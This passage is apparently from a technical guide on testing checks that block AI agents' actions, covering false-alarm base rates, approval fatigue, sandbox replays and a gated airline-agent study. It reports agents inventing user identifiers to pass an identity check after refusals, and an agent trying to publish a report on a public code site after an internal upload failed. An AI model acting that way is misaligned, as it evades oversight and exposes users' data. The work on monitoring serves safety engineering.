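In the earlier example, holds are for lawsuits half the time and for routine reviews the other half. Copying under a lawsuit hold always ends in a violation, while copying under a review hold does so 11% of the time. Without knowing the type, the enforcer estimates a risk of 55%. If B and S are both 4, the threshold is 50%, so it blocks the copy at an expected loss of 0.45 × 4, or 1.8.

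Now suppose the enforcer first lets the agent open the hold notice, which changes nothing. If the notice is for a lawsuit, the enforcer blocks the copy and loses no compliant runs. If it is for a review, the enforcer allows the copy, with an expected loss of 0.11 × 4, or 0.44. The average over both types is 0.22, so waiting reduces the expected loss by about 1.6, minus whatever loss opening the notice adds.

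Waiting would not help if the notice omitted the type of hold, because the risk would stay at 55%. It would also be a mistake if the next step were to make the copy, which the agent can't purge under the hold. Waiting makes sense when the next step is reversible and its result could move the estimated risk across the threshold.

Risk estimates can also jump for a single step and then fall back. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues therefore tested a firing delay, which triggers an alarm only after the risk has stayed above the threshold for a set number of events. The delay sometimes cut costs by 20% or more. In most settings it made no difference, often because the best delay was a single event, which means acting immediately. They also warn that a case may end before the next chance to decide. An agent's enforcer should use such a delay only while the proposed actions are reversible.

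### Wrong blocks when violations are rare

A check can detect nearly all violations and still be wrong most of the time when it blocks. SafetyDrift, the Markov-chain monitor for office work, detected 94.7% of violating runs and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe ones. Suppose an enforcer with the same error rates monitors 10,000 runs, 1% of which would violate the policy. It would correctly block about 95 of the 100 violating runs and wrongly block about 1,168 of the 9,900 compliant ones, so only about 7.5% of its blocks would be correct.

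The next table shows how this share depends on the violation rate, starting with the 53% in SafetyDrift's own test.

| Runs that would violate the policy | Correct blocks per 10,000 runs | Wrong blocks per 10,000 runs | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 4,998 | 557 | 90% |
| 10% | 947 | 1,062 | 47% |
| 1% | 95 | 1,168 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,179 | 0.8% |

At a violation rate of 1%, the check is worthwhile only if S is more than about 12 times B. The error rates are also uncertain because they come from only 72 test runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori give 95% confidence intervals of 83% to 99% for detection and 5% to 27% for false alarms. At the 1% violation rate, 17% of blocks would be correct using the best ends of both ranges, and 3% using the worst ends.

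Security researchers have long known about this problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, who argued that intrusion detectors need very low false-alarm rates because attacks are rare. According to the review, most machine-learning detectors still raise false alarms on about one harmless case in a hundred, and a few reach one in a thousand. If SafetyDrift's detection rate stayed the same, about half of its blocks would be correct at a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred, and about 90% at one in a thousand.

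*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected. They recommend accepting the false alarms and having analysts sort them, because a detector that raised fewer alarms might miss attacks. That advice suits a system that sends alerts, but an enforcer that wrongly refuses an action stops compliant work at once, unless it refers the decision to a person.

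Asking a person for approval works only if they read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

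In the same test, Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic ran the test on its own product, and the figure does not measure how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. The results for human reviewers still suggest that an enforcer should ask people only rarely, such as when the next action is irreversible and the estimated risk is close to the threshold.

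### Testing a check when blocking hides the outcome

A log doesn't show how a blocked run would have ended, so an engineer who examines only the runs that continued will find missed violations but no wrong blocks. Three kinds of test can reveal wrong blocks.

**An engineer can test an early check by logging its decisions without enforcing them.** The enforcer records each action it would have refused, lets the run continue, and compares its decision with the outcome. Ordinary checks for immediate violations can stay on, and the engineer records each of their refusals as an attempted violation. In each run, only the first action the early check would have refused is informative, because enforcing that refusal would have changed everything after it.

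This method estimates the false-alarm rate well but may need many runs to estimate the detection rate. With a violation rate of 1%, 1,000 runs contain about ten violations. If the check detects nine of them, its true detection rate could be between about 55% and nearly 100%. The method also exposes the organisation to the violations the check is meant to prevent, so it suits reversible actions better than irreversible ones.

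**An engineer can test refusals by replaying the refused actions in a sandbox.** The harness saves the agent's history and the state of its tools just before a refusal. The engineer restores both in the sandbox and continues the run many times, allowing the action in half of the continuations and refusing it in the other half. The runs that allow the action give an estimate of p, and the runs that refuse it show how often the agent still finishes its task.

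A few continuations are rarely enough to estimate the risk. If three out of 20 end in a violation, the estimate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 38%. With 30 violations in 200 continuations, it narrows to about 10% to 21%. The sandbox also has to produce outside events at realistic rates, because if no hold ever arrives, every copy will look safe.

Replaying a log without the enforcer can also corrupt the result, because calls that the enforcer refused in the original run would now execute. The benchmark used in *Reason Less, Verify More* scores a run by repeating its recorded actions in a fresh environment that has no enforcer, so the researchers removed refused calls from the record before scoring.

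If the enforcer blocks an action as a dead end, a single allowed completion after that action shows that the block was wrong. The engineer can search for one from each policy state in which the enforcer refused an action, then run it in the sandbox to confirm that the tools can carry it out. Sandbox continuations alone can't prove that an action is a dead end, because the agent may have missed a compliant route every time. The engineer can also run the search on allowed actions to find dead ends that the enforcer failed to block.

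### Agents that look for another route

Neither log-only tests nor Markov chains fitted to unguarded runs include the new plans an agent makes after a refusal. Those plans may be better or worse than the old ones.

Sah (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested two small language models on airline and retail customer service. Dantas and colleagues cite this study for agents finding other unsafe routes. After a refusal, the agents recovered at most 21% of the time on the simpler tasks and almost never on complex retail tasks. Many of the unsafe successes came from agents inventing user identifiers to get past a required identity check. A log-only test could have shown that the enforcer recognised the forbidden actions, but not how rarely the agents would recover from a refusal.

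Anthropic gives a more favourable account of its own agent, saying that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how long the agent can repeat itself. But a setback can also make an agent's next plan riskier. In one incident at the company, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked that attempt. The upload failed for a technical reason, but a block could prompt a similar response.

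A final test therefore has to enforce the check. The engineer can randomly assign runs to early blocking or log-only mode, keep the ordinary next-step checks on in both groups, and compare violations, completed tasks and cleanup work. This measures the overall effect of early blocking. Sandbox replays help identify which individual refusals were wrong.

### A study in which refusals raised task success

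*Reason Less, Verify More* measured such an overall effect, although its checks used only the proposed action and the current database. The study used 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, even if the policy forbids it, so an agent can cancel an ineligible ticket and receive no error. In 78% of the failed runs, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported a problem.

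The researchers added four gates, which are short programs that can refuse a call but can't change any data. The gates checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the allowance rules, whether the agent was trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it had read a record before changing it. Each refusal gave the agent a reason.

| Test with gpt-4o-mini | Success without gates | Success with gates |
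|---|---|---|
| Main test, 250 runs per condition | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Repeat with new random seeds, 750 runs per condition | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| 26 tasks on which a gate refused something | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| 24 tasks on which no gate did | 46.7% | 51.7% |

The gain in the main test was 12.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 to 21.2. Most of the gain came from tasks on which a gate refused an action, as expected if the refusals caused it. The change on the other tasks was small enough to be due to chance. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

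The gain makes sense because the agent can't complete the task correctly once a forbidden cancellation has changed the database. The result supports stopping an agent before it does lasting damage. But every gate waited for the forbidden call, so the result doesn't show that blocking several steps earlier is better than blocking at the forbidden step.

The researchers also examined each refusal, including those by a fifth gate for basic-economy tickets that they left out of the main tests. They counted a refusal as right if the benchmark's reference solution did not include the refused call. The last column shows how the success rate changed when they removed that gate from the set of five.

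| Gate | Refusals | Share counted as right | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before write | 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, even though its decisions followed fixed rules. The passenger gate made no recorded mistakes, yet success rose when the researchers removed it, so even correct refusals may not help the agent finish. The counts may also understate the gates' errors, because a call missing from the reference solution isn't necessarily forbidden.

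*Reason Less, Verify More* attributes almost all of the 12.4-point gain to the cancellation gate, but the removal test supports this only weakly. If that gate had produced nearly the whole gain, removing it should have lowered the score by much more than 2 points, unless the other gates made up for its absence.

With the stronger model gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The confidence interval for the increase ran from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and the researchers did not repeat the test. On three tasks, the gates blocked calls and success fell. In one gpt-4o-mini task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

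The gates didn't help in a retail test, where the tools already rejected many forbidden calls. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance, but a coding error in one gate also blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. The only positive result comes from one set of airline tasks, and the researchers tested the gates on those same tasks throughout. They also didn't test whether stronger instructions would have worked as well, or measure how much of the gain came from the reasons the gates returned.

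### Signs that a deployed check needs changing

The number of refusals alone is weak evidence of whether a check works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a refusal, and treats this as evidence that the check works without slowing legitimate tasks. A check that is usually wrong could produce the same figure. A high safety score is equally ambiguous, since agents also scored well when a guard inverted its predictions and stopped nearly all work. The following signs are more useful.

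| Sign | Likely problem | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Completion falls, but violations do not | over-blocking | sandbox replays of a random sample of refusals |
| People overturn many refusals | over-blocking | whether the share of correct blocks is below B/(B + S) |
| One rule causes most refusals | the rule is too broad or has an error | refused calls that the policy allows |
| The agent proposes the same call repeatedly | the refusal gives no usable reason, or no compliant route remains | a search for an allowed completion |
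| People often have to undo steps after a block | the check fires too late | the first step they had to undo |
| The enforcer refuses every action, including ending the session | the run is already in a dead end | the last point at which an allowed completion existed |

Frequent wrong blocks don't always mean the engineer should loosen the check. If B = 1 and S = 4, the check breaks even when 20% of its blocks are correct, so it is worth keeping even if three-quarters of them are wrong. The same check would do far more harm than good if B = 4 and S = 1.

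When a check fires too late, the engineer can search the log for the last state from which an allowed completion existed. If the agent's next action removed every allowed completion, the enforcer should have refused that action, and the number of steps from there to the actual block measures the delay. If an outside event removed them, such as a hold that arrived after a copy, refusing an action at that point would not have helped. The engineer then has to reconsider the decision to allow the copy, using the observed frequency of such holds to help estimate p.
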